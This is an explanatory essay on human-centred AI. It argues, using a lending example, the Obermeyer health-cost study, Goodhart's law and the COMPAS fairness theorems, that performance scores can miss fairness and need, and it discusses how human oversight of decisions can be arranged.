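# Human-centred AI and the limits of performance metrics: fairness, trust, explainability and human oversight

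## What is human-centred AI, and what is it an alternative to?

Human-centred AI is an approach to artificial intelligence that involves designing and judging systems by what they do for people, and giving people insight into them and control over them. Its advocates present it as an alternative to the usual way of building a machine-learning system, in which software searches for the model with the best numerical score and people accept it. A bank might choose a model for its lending decisions this way, for example.

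The bank has records of past loans. Each record holds what the bank knew about the borrower at the time (income, debts, years in the same job) and whether the borrower then repaid or defaulted. The bank's engineers want a model that estimates the probability of default from a new applicant's details. A model here means a formula with many adjustable numbers. The engineers set some records aside and give the rest to a training program. The program compares the model's estimates with what the borrowers did, changes the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

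Engineers then usually train several candidate models, and a script scores each one on records not used in training, because a model can do well on its own training loans merely by fitting their quirks. The script keeps the model with the best score, and a last batch of unused records gives an estimate of how that model will do with new applicants. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) describes much the same routine in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), but leaves some room for judgement: training continues until "the most appropriate model emerges". Once a bank equates "most appropriate" with "highest score", however, nobody has to look at a single decision. Automatically choosing or training a model to get the best value of a numerical score is called metric optimisation.

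People still set up the process by picking the records, deciding what counts as a default and choosing the score. Chancellor (2022), in *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, argues that a problem statement of this kind already expresses a position because it reflects its makers' assumptions about what matters.

### Reading the score

Suppose the bank tests the winning model on 1,000 past borrowers. The model flags a borrower when the estimated probability of default exceeds a cut-off the bank chooses. The counts here are invented.

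| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all borrowers whom the model classes correctly: (80 + 780) / 1,000, or 86%.
- The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome in question, here default: 100 / 1,000, or 10%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags: 120 / 900, or about 13%.
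- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses: 20 / 100, or 20%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome: 80 / 200, or 40%.

The same 120 people are 13% of the good payers, which a bank might find tolerable, but 60% of everyone the bank would have refused. A model that flags nobody is right about 900 borrowers out of 1,000. Its accuracy is therefore 90%, higher than that of the model in the table, and a script that selected models on accuracy alone would pick it.

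Engineers know this and have other scores. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the positive predictive value and the share of defaulters that the model catches. It is 0.53 for the model in the table and, by convention, zero for the model that flags nobody. A better score can fix that fault, but it doesn't tell the bank where to put the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more defaulters but also turns away more people who would have repaid, so somebody has to judge how bad one error is compared with the other. Even businesses differ on this. Suade Labs, one of PDPC's cases, sells regulatory software to financial institutions and generally tunes its model to favour false positives over false negatives. Its user research found that some clients preferred the reverse, so Suade has a person supervise the model and adjust it to each client's wishes.

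### Ghai's argument

Bhavya Ghai makes a general case against relying on performance metrics alone in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), a doctoral dissertation in computer science at Stony Brook University. Ghai writes that most of the literature had pursued fully automated methods that optimise some performance metric, but that fairness, trust and explainability are "subjective in nature, context-dependent, and might not correlate with conventional performance metrics". Ghai proposes a semi-automated approach with more transparency and human control, and most of the dissertation describes tools and experiments to that end.

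This combines three claims about values and one about what to do. They need to be considered separately, because any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Fairness is subjective if people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a decision was fair, and no measurement would show that one of them is mistaken. Ghai points out that researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible, and don't agree on which is best. In the bank example, one person may think it fair to treat identical finances identically, while another objects that the finances themselves reflect past discrimination. Such disagreement doesn't quite show that fairness is subjective, because people also disagree about matters that have a right answer.

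Context-dependence means that the right standard changes with the task and the audience. Ghai gives the example of explanations, from which developers, decision-makers and the people affected by a decision each need something different. These standards need not be subjective, since everyone might agree that a refused applicant should learn what to change before applying again, and that a regulator should see how the model treats whole groups. Context-dependence doesn't rule out scores either, because an engineer could in principle write a separate score for each context.

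Whether these values rise and fall with performance is an empirical question, and Ghai claims only that they "might not". Ghai and two co-authors tested this by applying up to three fairness-enhancing interventions at different stages of building a model, then computing the rank correlation between F1 and several fairness metrics. The correlation coefficient fell as the number of interventions rose. But computing a correlation required them to express fairness as a number, which is in tension with the claim that fairness is subjective. And if accuracy and a fairness metric diverge, one obvious response is to add the fairness metric to the score, so a weak correlation supports richer scores at least as directly as it supports human control. Fairness could also be subjective and still correlate with performance, since borrowers might each judge fairness by their own standards and all find a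 more accurate lender fairer.

The case for the remedy needs a different kind of evidence, about people. Even if no formula can fully capture fairness, a loan officer might judge it worse than an imperfect formula does. The bank might also want a named person to answer for its refusals even if scores captured all three values perfectly, and accountability is among the benefits that Ghai hopes for. On fairness, the dissertation is more guarded than its title suggests. Ghai writes that a human in the loop might improve *perceived* fairness, which is a weaker claim than saying that decisions would become fairer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, counts credit approvals among the consequential decisions that organisations now automate. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) warns that simply adding a human to such a process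 does not inherently ensure better outcomes.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry behind this argument predates machine learning's commercial success. Chancellor traces it to the 1970s, when software engineers used the phrase "human-oriented design" to distinguish their work from projects with a purely technical focus. Mike Cooley, an engineer whose profession was moving from the drawing board to computer-aided design, coined the term "human-centred systems" in *Architect or Bee?* for technology that preserves or enhances workers' skills. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, turned such concerns into a working method in which they watch people at their tasks, build a prototype, let them try it and revise it.

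The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote those methods into a standard, first as ISO 13407 and then as ISO 9241-210. The current edition is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. It defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying knowledge of ergonomics and usability. Under the standard, designers should start from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments, involve users throughout, revise the design based on users' evaluations, and work in repeated rounds. The design should address the whole user experience, and the team should include people from different disciplines. ISO lists automated banking systems among the examples of what the standard covers.

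ISO chose the word "human" over "user" to include people whom designers do not usually count as users. At the bank, the loan officer uses the model, but the applicant, who may never touch it, lives with the result. The standard also applies the idea of accuracy to people, defining effectiveness as the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". A model's 86% accuracy does not measure this. Loan officers who work with the model might make better or worse decisions than they did before, and the bank would have to observe them to find out. Human-centred design in this older sense did use measurement, but it measured how well people achieved their goals with a system.

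Human-centred AI became a named part of this tradition around 2020. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) credits the first systematic frameworks to Xu in 2019 and to Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman argued that designers can increase automation without giving up human control, whereas an older view treated the two as a trade-off.

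### In, on and over the loop

"Human control" covers quite different arrangements, which are commonly described in terms of a loop. A person *in* the loop approves each decision. At the bank, the loan officer reads the model's estimate and must sign any refusal before it goes out. A person *on* the loop monitors the decisions the model issues by itself and can step in. A person *over* the loop sets the aims and reviews the overall results. This might be a credit committee that fixes the cut-off, studies the refusals every quarter and can withdraw the model, but doesn't see individual decisions before the applicants do. Anyone who has one of these checking roles and the power to intervene is an overseer.

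Other sources define these roles differently. PDPC treats "over the loop" as another name for "on the loop". *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group for the European Commission, calls the widest role "human-in-command", meaning someone who oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decides whether, when and how to use it. This is close to "over the loop" as defined above.

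*Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to military control engineering in the 1950s, with a first clear appearance in print in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report. Engineers then wanted missile fire-control systems to be precise and stable, and the human operator was the part whose behaviour they could not write as an equation. Birmingham and Taylor advised in 1954 that the operator's task should be, wherever practicable, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier", and that machinery should replace people where feasible. Monitoring for safety was a separate, secondary role. Anderson and Fort think the tension between the human as component and the human as overseer never went away, and that it makes such terms a poor basis for ethics. An officer who signs two hundred refusals a day on a model's advice is formally in the loop, but may be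 closer to a component than an overseer.

How much people should be involved depends partly on the decision. PDPC advises firms to consider the probability and severity of harm, and whether human review is feasible. Grab, a ride-hailing company, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, and a poor one does little harm, so it reviews the model's performance instead of having people review each allocation. Loan decisions come more slowly and a wrong refusal can harm the applicant far more, so the bank could realistically choose to have people review them.

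### A loose term

Writers use "human-centred" to mean several things. Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) complained in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* that the term had no clear definition, and Chancellor says much the same of "human-centered machine learning". Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, found that scholars, companies and regulators mix four themes when they talk about it: supporting human skills without displacing them, building values such as transparency into systems, using human performance as a benchmark, and studying AI systems with the methods of psychology.

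These can conflict. The bank's model could match the error rates of its loan officers and then run without human oversight. Under the benchmark theme, this would be a human-centred achievement, yet it is also pure metric optimisation. Serafini and colleagues would exclude it because their definition rules out full autonomy and requires that people can always intervene. They give granting a mortgage as a clear example of an action that matters to the person concerned. Chancellor asks that technical innovation be balanced with "an equivalent focus on human and social concerns", a test that an automated lender with careful safeguards might pass. Chancellor also allows that the human-centred choice may be not to build a model.

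Guest goes further and doubts that the label picks out a distinct kind of AI. On this view, all AI takes over some human cognitive labour and depends on people whom the technology tends to hide, so AI without human involvement could not exist. This is a fair correction to talk of "fully automated" lending, which relies on the work of engineers, clerks and past borrowers. But a bank where somebody can find out why the model flagged an applicant and reverse the refusal still differs in practice from one where nobody can.

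Ghai's argument depends on that difference. The difference also fits *Defining Human-Centered AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2023), a literature review that singles out two concepts as very important, enhancing people's abilities and giving them control over the system. From here on, "human-centred AI" therefore means, as in the opening definition, that people judge a system by what it does for people, and that they have insight into it and control over it. The definition treats insight and control as a means of benefiting people, but they may not achieve that aim. For example, a bank could show its officers everything about the model and let them overrule any estimate, and they might still turn away more good payers than the model would alone.

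## What can a performance score miss?

The score the bank's script maximises results from a chain of choices. The bank starts from a value, such as lending to people who will be better off for it, and narrows this to a concept, say creditworthiness. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so the engineers use a proxy, something they can measure in its place. Here the proxy is whether a past borrower missed three payments in a row. They use a score such as F1 to summarise how well the model predicts that proxy. The training program usually can't work on F1 directly, because F1 jumps whenever a borrower crosses the cut-off, so it reduces a smoother measure of error, called the training target.

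Each step can leave something out. Creditworthiness concerns whether the bank gets its money back, not whether the loan helped the borrower. The payment record doesn't distinguish a borrower who repaid comfortably from one who went without heating to repay, and it contains nothing on applicants the bank refused. F1 counts a missed default on $500 the same as one on $50,000. It also pools all borrowers, so a model can do well overall and badly for a small group. The training target may reward better estimates far from the cut-off, where they don't change any decision. Only the last of these losses would show up in the score on unused records, because those records contain the same proxy as the training records.

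### Testing a measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms discussed in fairness research come from mismatches between a concept and the way a system measures it. They use the social science term "construct" for an abstraction, such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, that researchers must infer from observations. This inference always involves assumptions, even when the quantity looks simple. For example, the UK's Universal Credit benefits system calculated monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window. A claimant paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

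One check on a measure is its reliability, meaning that it gives similar results when the thing measured hasn't changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven tests:

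- Face validity: the results look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. Income alone fails as a measure of socioeconomic status for a wealthy artist who earns little.
- Convergent validity: the results agree with those of other, already validated measures of the same concept.
- Discriminant validity: the results don't track a different concept more closely than they should. A measure of socioeconomic status that correlated perfectly with gender would be suspect.
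- Predictive validity: the results predict related facts that played no part in building the measure.
- Hypothesis validity: the results support substantive hypotheses about the concept, for example that people of lower status tend to have worse health.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using the measure are ones that people are willing to accept.

Validity is a matter of degree, so no measure passes or fails outright. The usual checks in machine learning do not replace these tests. Testing a model on records not used in training shows only that it can predict the same proxy for new records. Agreement between models can also mislead. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts new arrests as new crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, but they would all share the error.

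### When cost stood in for need

The best-known example comes from American hospitals, many of which ran "high-risk care management" programmes in the 2010s. These gave patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places were expensive, so hospitals used commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. Outsiders rarely see how such a product works, but the researchers had its inputs, its predictions, the outcome it was built to predict and the patients' later health records.

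The study's main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If the score measured need, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score.

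The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year, and patients with the same score had similar costs whether they were Black or white. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap in spending, even a more accurate prediction of costs would have understated Black patients' needs.

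They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome each model predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
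| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so a script that selected models by how well they predicted cost would keep the one trained on cost. Comparing scores could not settle which outcome to use, although the choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The study's most quoted figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill.

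Doctors made the final enrolment decision for many of these patients, but their decisions changed the share of Black patients little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within the same bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

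The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

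Later studies re-analysed the case rather than auditing the revised product in use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method for detecting biased targets in small samples. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets in a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race, and reported that the method could identify the least biased of the three. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examined the choice of risk factors used in such a model, which the experiments above had held fixed.

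The validity tests might not have caught the problem in advance. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional evaluation, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach treat the same case as a failure of discriminant, predictive and consequential validity. The disagreement is partly about which concept a reviewer would have had in mind. Cost is a poor measure of need, but the tests can detect this only if the reviewer first specifies need as the concept to be measured and then finds separate evidence of it. Jacobs and Wallach also knew the study's results, which makes the failures easier to see.

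### The same problem in benchmarks

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, compare their models on benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with rules for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. About 78% of the articles presenting these benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

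In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. Two benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do. Benchmarks for bias often failed this test. One of them, BBQ, includes a question which says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage gives no way to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore report progress on bias after improving only a model's reasoning, and BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

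This evidence is limited because Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which can make scores on quite different tests rise together. Also, if "bias" covers several distinct things, good benchmarks for it need not agree. Still, researchers can use measurements like those of Desai and colleagues to find out that a score is misleading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating a capability as a hidden quantity and several benchmarks as imperfect indicators of it.

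### When a measure becomes a target

Cost was a poor proxy for need from the start, but even a good proxy can become a poor one when people optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. Central banks had picked monetary measures that moved with inflation and made them targets, and in most cases the relationship broke down. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that training a model makes a measure the target by definition.

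Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can go wrong. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs nothing more than noise. Suppose that each candidate's score S is the sum of its true value V and some noise N:

S = V + N

Let V and N be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now take a candidate that scores 4. V and N have the same distribution, and S treats them alike, so once we know only their sum, we have no reason to expect either to be larger than the other. Their expected values must be equal and must add up to 4. The candidate's expected value is therefore 2, half its score. More generally, for normal variables with mean 0,

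E[V | S = s] = s × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N)).

Picking the highest score is still sensible here, because a higher score means a higher expected value, but it would be a mistake to treat the score as the candidate's true value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule can be used to discount each score for its noise. The discount matters most when some scores are noisier than others. If the noise has variance 3, a candidate scoring 6 has an expected value of only 1.5, so the candidate scoring 4 in the first example is the better choice.

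The bank's engineers already guard against one form of this problem. The model that scores best among many was probably lucky on the records used to compare them, so they test it again on a final, unused batch. This corrects for the luck but not for the difference between missed payments and whatever the bank cares about, because that difference is the same in every batch.

In the extremal variant, selection reaches cases where the relationship no longer holds. Years in the same job may predict repayment among most borrowers, but an applicant with forty-five years in one job may be about to retire and lose the salary. This is harder to foresee because the records contain few such people. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link. If careful people tend to open savings accounts, having one suggests a careful borrower, but it stops being a useful sign once the bank makes every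 applicant open one. In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the measure in ways that serve their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British authorities in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and found that people were breeding them.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to the earlier post on which the paper builds, disputes this grouping because the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Goodhart was describing a relationship that breaks under pressure, but in the example above the relationship between V and S never changes. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match the original discussion.

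In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of heavily optimising a measure depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. They call the law "weak" when further optimisation is useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful. They find that long-tailed errors, where huge gaps are not so rare, favour Goodhart effects. Even a high average correlation between the measure and the goal doesn't show whether further optimisation is useless or harmful at the top of the range.

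Thomas and Uminsky collect examples of metrics failing in practice. Wells Fargo, an American bank, treated the number of products it sold to each customer as a measure of long-term relationships. Under intense pressure to raise that number, staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. After England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. Thomas and Uminsky chose these examples to illustrate a problem, so we can't infer from them how often targets work. They recommend keeping metrics but using several at once, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people most affected.

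### Four meanings of "cannot be reduced to a score"

The health-cost study counts against the strongest reading of the claim that a value cannot be reduced to a score, which is that the value cannot be measured at all. Obermeyer and colleagues found the harm by measuring illness, and their remedy was a better metric. People working without measurements can miss a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis before anyone had independently evaluated it. An outside test on 38,455 hospitalisations found that it caught only a third of cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians, who saw the alerts one patient at a time, could not have worked this out. Need may be easier to measure than fairness, though, since blood tests can reveal illness. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness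 "essentially contested" because people understand it in conflicting ways, so anyone who wants to measure it must first state which understanding they mean.

A more modest objection is that one number is not enough. The table of three models supports this, because a reader given only the cost column would miss the other two. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) defend numerical assessment because people can standardise it and use it to compare systems, but they too would combine it with qualitative assessment, as a doctor both orders blood tests and asks how the patient feels. Anyone who uses several measures has to weigh them against each other, as the manufacturer did in its combined index. Piorkowski and colleagues count over 70 metrics for fairness alone, and whoever runs a programme with limited places must still decide who comes first.

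It may also be unsafe to optimise a value that can be measured. The number of chronic conditions worked well as a check on the cost model, which had not been trained to predict it, but it could work less well as a training target. A condition enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor, so the count partly reflects access to care, and hospitals might record more diagnoses if doing so won their patients places. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* similarly warns that the hospital records used in its own audit miss some patients who should have returned, and that these gaps are more likely to affect disadvantaged groups. One precaution is to keep some evidence, such as blood test results, out of the training target and use it only for checking.

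Finally, the objection may be about who has the authority to decide. The manufacturer had defensible reasons to predict cost, since the programmes aimed partly to save money and the rest of the industry also predicted cost. No measurement could establish that need should count for more than savings, or which of two conflicting measures of fairness should prevail. Jacobs and Wallach argue that treating such choices as mathematics hides them from the people they are most likely to affect. Improving the metrics would not resolve this objection. This reading best fits Ghai's description of fairness as subjective, but it supports less human control than Ghai proposes. A hospital board that listened to patients, chose the target openly and reviewed it each year would meet the objection, even if nobody checked the model's individual decisions.

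## Can fairness be written as a formula?

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven formulas for fairness that researchers have proposed for predictive systems. Each requires some quantity, such as the share of people whom a system wrongly flags, to be the same in every group.

Consider a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Let Y be 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 for a person who doesn't. Ŷ is 1 if the tool flags the person as high risk, S is the score between 0 and 1 behind the flag, and G is the person's group, A or B. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) then means the share of group A that the tool flags. Four definitions from this family, and one of a different kind, come up again and again:

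- Demographic parity: the tool flags the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
- Equal error rates: the false positive rate is the same in each group, and so is the false negative rate. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B), and P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Predictive parity: the positive predictive value is the same in each group, so a flag is equally reliable. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).
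- Calibration within groups: of the people with a score of s, a share s reoffends in each group. P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every s.
- Individual fairness: similar people get similar scores. For any two people x and x′, |S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′), where d measures how different they are for the purpose at hand and L is a constant.

Demographic parity ignores what people go on to do. If the groups reoffend at different rates, even a tool that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would violate it, and Hedden notes that many researchers reject it for this reason. An auditor checks for equal error rates by starting from what people did and looking at how the tool had classed them, and checks predictive parity or calibration by starting from the tool's output and looking at what people then did. Individual fairness doesn't require groups, but somebody has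 to choose d, the measure of how alike two people are. Two defendants may have the same number of arrests but come from neighbourhoods that the police patrol very differently, and people who disagree about fairness will probably disagree about whether these two are alike.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, the tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, became the test case for these definitions. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire that covers prior arrests, friends' criminal behaviour, work, housing, drug use and personality, but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with defendants' later records. It reported that COMPAS made mistakes about equally often for Black and white defendants, but wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often mislabelled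 white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. In a separate rebuttal, Flores and colleagues pointed out that roughly the same percentage of each group reoffended at each score.

ProPublica and the tool's defenders were each right by their own measure. ProPublica objected that a Black defendant who would have stayed out of trouble was more likely to get a high score than a white defendant who would have done the same. The tool's defenders cared that a high score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that the maxim of treating like cases alike doesn't resolve the dispute. ProPublica counted defendants as alike if they behaved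 the same way, whereas its critics counted them as alike if they had the same score.

Both sides also used arrests as a proxy for crimes, as the tool did. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score perfectly calibrated to arrests overstates the risk that Black defendants will commit crimes, and neither side's measure would reveal the error.

### Why both sides could not be satisfied

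The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity in 2017 that explains the conflict. It takes only counting to derive. In a group of n people with base rate p, pn people reoffend. The tool catches all of them except the share it misses, so

true positives = pn × (1 − FNR),

where FNR is the false negative rate. The positive predictive value, PPV, fixes how many wrong flags accompany the correct ones. If PPV is 75%, there is one wrong flag for every three correct ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Therefore

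false positives = pn × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the (1 − p)n people who don't reoffend:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are equal and p/(1 − p) is not, so their false positive rates must differ. Here are two invented groups with base rates of 50% and 30%:

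| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 100 | 60 |
| Not flagged but reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Not flagged and don't reoffend | 400 | 640 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

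Suppose a court also insists on equal false positive rates. It could lower group A's rate to 8.6% and keep PPV at 75%, but the tool would then catch only about 129 of the group's 500 reoffenders, a false negative rate of 74%. Raising group B's rate to 20% with the same PPV is impossible, because the tool would wrongly flag 140 people and would need to correctly flag 420, but group B has only 300 reoffenders. The court could instead equalise the rates by letting the tool wrongly flag 80 more people in group B, but this would lower the group's PPV to 56% and help no one in group A.

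Replacing the tool with a person would not get round this. The identity holds for any yes-or-no prediction, including a judge's.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem about three conditions on scores. The first is calibration within groups. The other two are kinds of balance, which require the average score among people who reoffend to be the same in each group, and likewise among people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, giving 1 to everyone who reoffends and 0 to everyone else.

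There is a short proof. Let m₁ be the average score of people who reoffend and m₀ the average score of people who don't. Balance means that both groups have the same m₁ and m₀. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, so in each group

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

Write this out for both groups and subtract one equation from the other:

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀).

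If the base rates differ, we can divide by their difference, which leaves m₁ − m₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so m₁ must be 1 and m₀ must be 0, which is perfect prediction.

A tool that gives yes-or-no flags can also avoid the trade-off implied by Chouldechova's identity if it never flags anyone wrongly, though few real tools come close to that. Its PPV would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups, and it could miss the same share of reoffenders in each.

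*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers on educational and employment tests found conflicts of this kind long before COMPAS. In the 1960s and 1970s, they proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

Calibration does not even guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a court flags everyone with a score above 0.5, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. In group A, half of those flagged have a score of 0.9 and half have 0.6, so 75% of them reoffend. In group B, everyone flagged has a score of 0.6, so only 60% reoffend. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives a method for restoring predictive parity with the smallest loss of accuracy. The court must know each person's group, apply different rules to different groups, and sometimes decide partly at random, and a defendant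 might reasonably call any of these unfair.

### How far the impossibility reaches

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people demand in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed differences of up to five percentage points between groups. They found many combinations of error rates and PPV that meet this looser standard when the groups' base rates differ by less than 20 points.

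In the invented example above, where the base rates differ by exactly 20 points, the gaps between the groups on all three measures can only just be kept within five points. If the court raises the cut-off for group A, the tool flags 334 people in that group, of whom 270 reoffend. In group B it flags 233, of whom 177 reoffend. PPV is then 81% in group A and 76% in group B, the false negative rates are 46% and 41%, and the false positive rates are 12.8% and 8.0%.

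Bell and colleagues also looked for such solutions in five real datasets, covering exam results, loans, diabetes and census data. For each of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race, they had a program search for a set of people whom a tool could flag while keeping all three measures nearly equal. Only three combinations had no such set at any size. Base rates near 50% made the search easier. In American data on commuting times, base rates ranged from 49% to 69% between racial groups, and a fair set existed for flagging any share of people from 5% to 55%. The gap was slightly smaller in Ukrainian results for German exams, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, but no fair set existed.

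These results show that fair selections exist, but they do not show that anyone can find them in time to use them. The program used everyone's actual outcome in its search, whereas a court has to decide before the outcome occurs. Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that makes such a selection.

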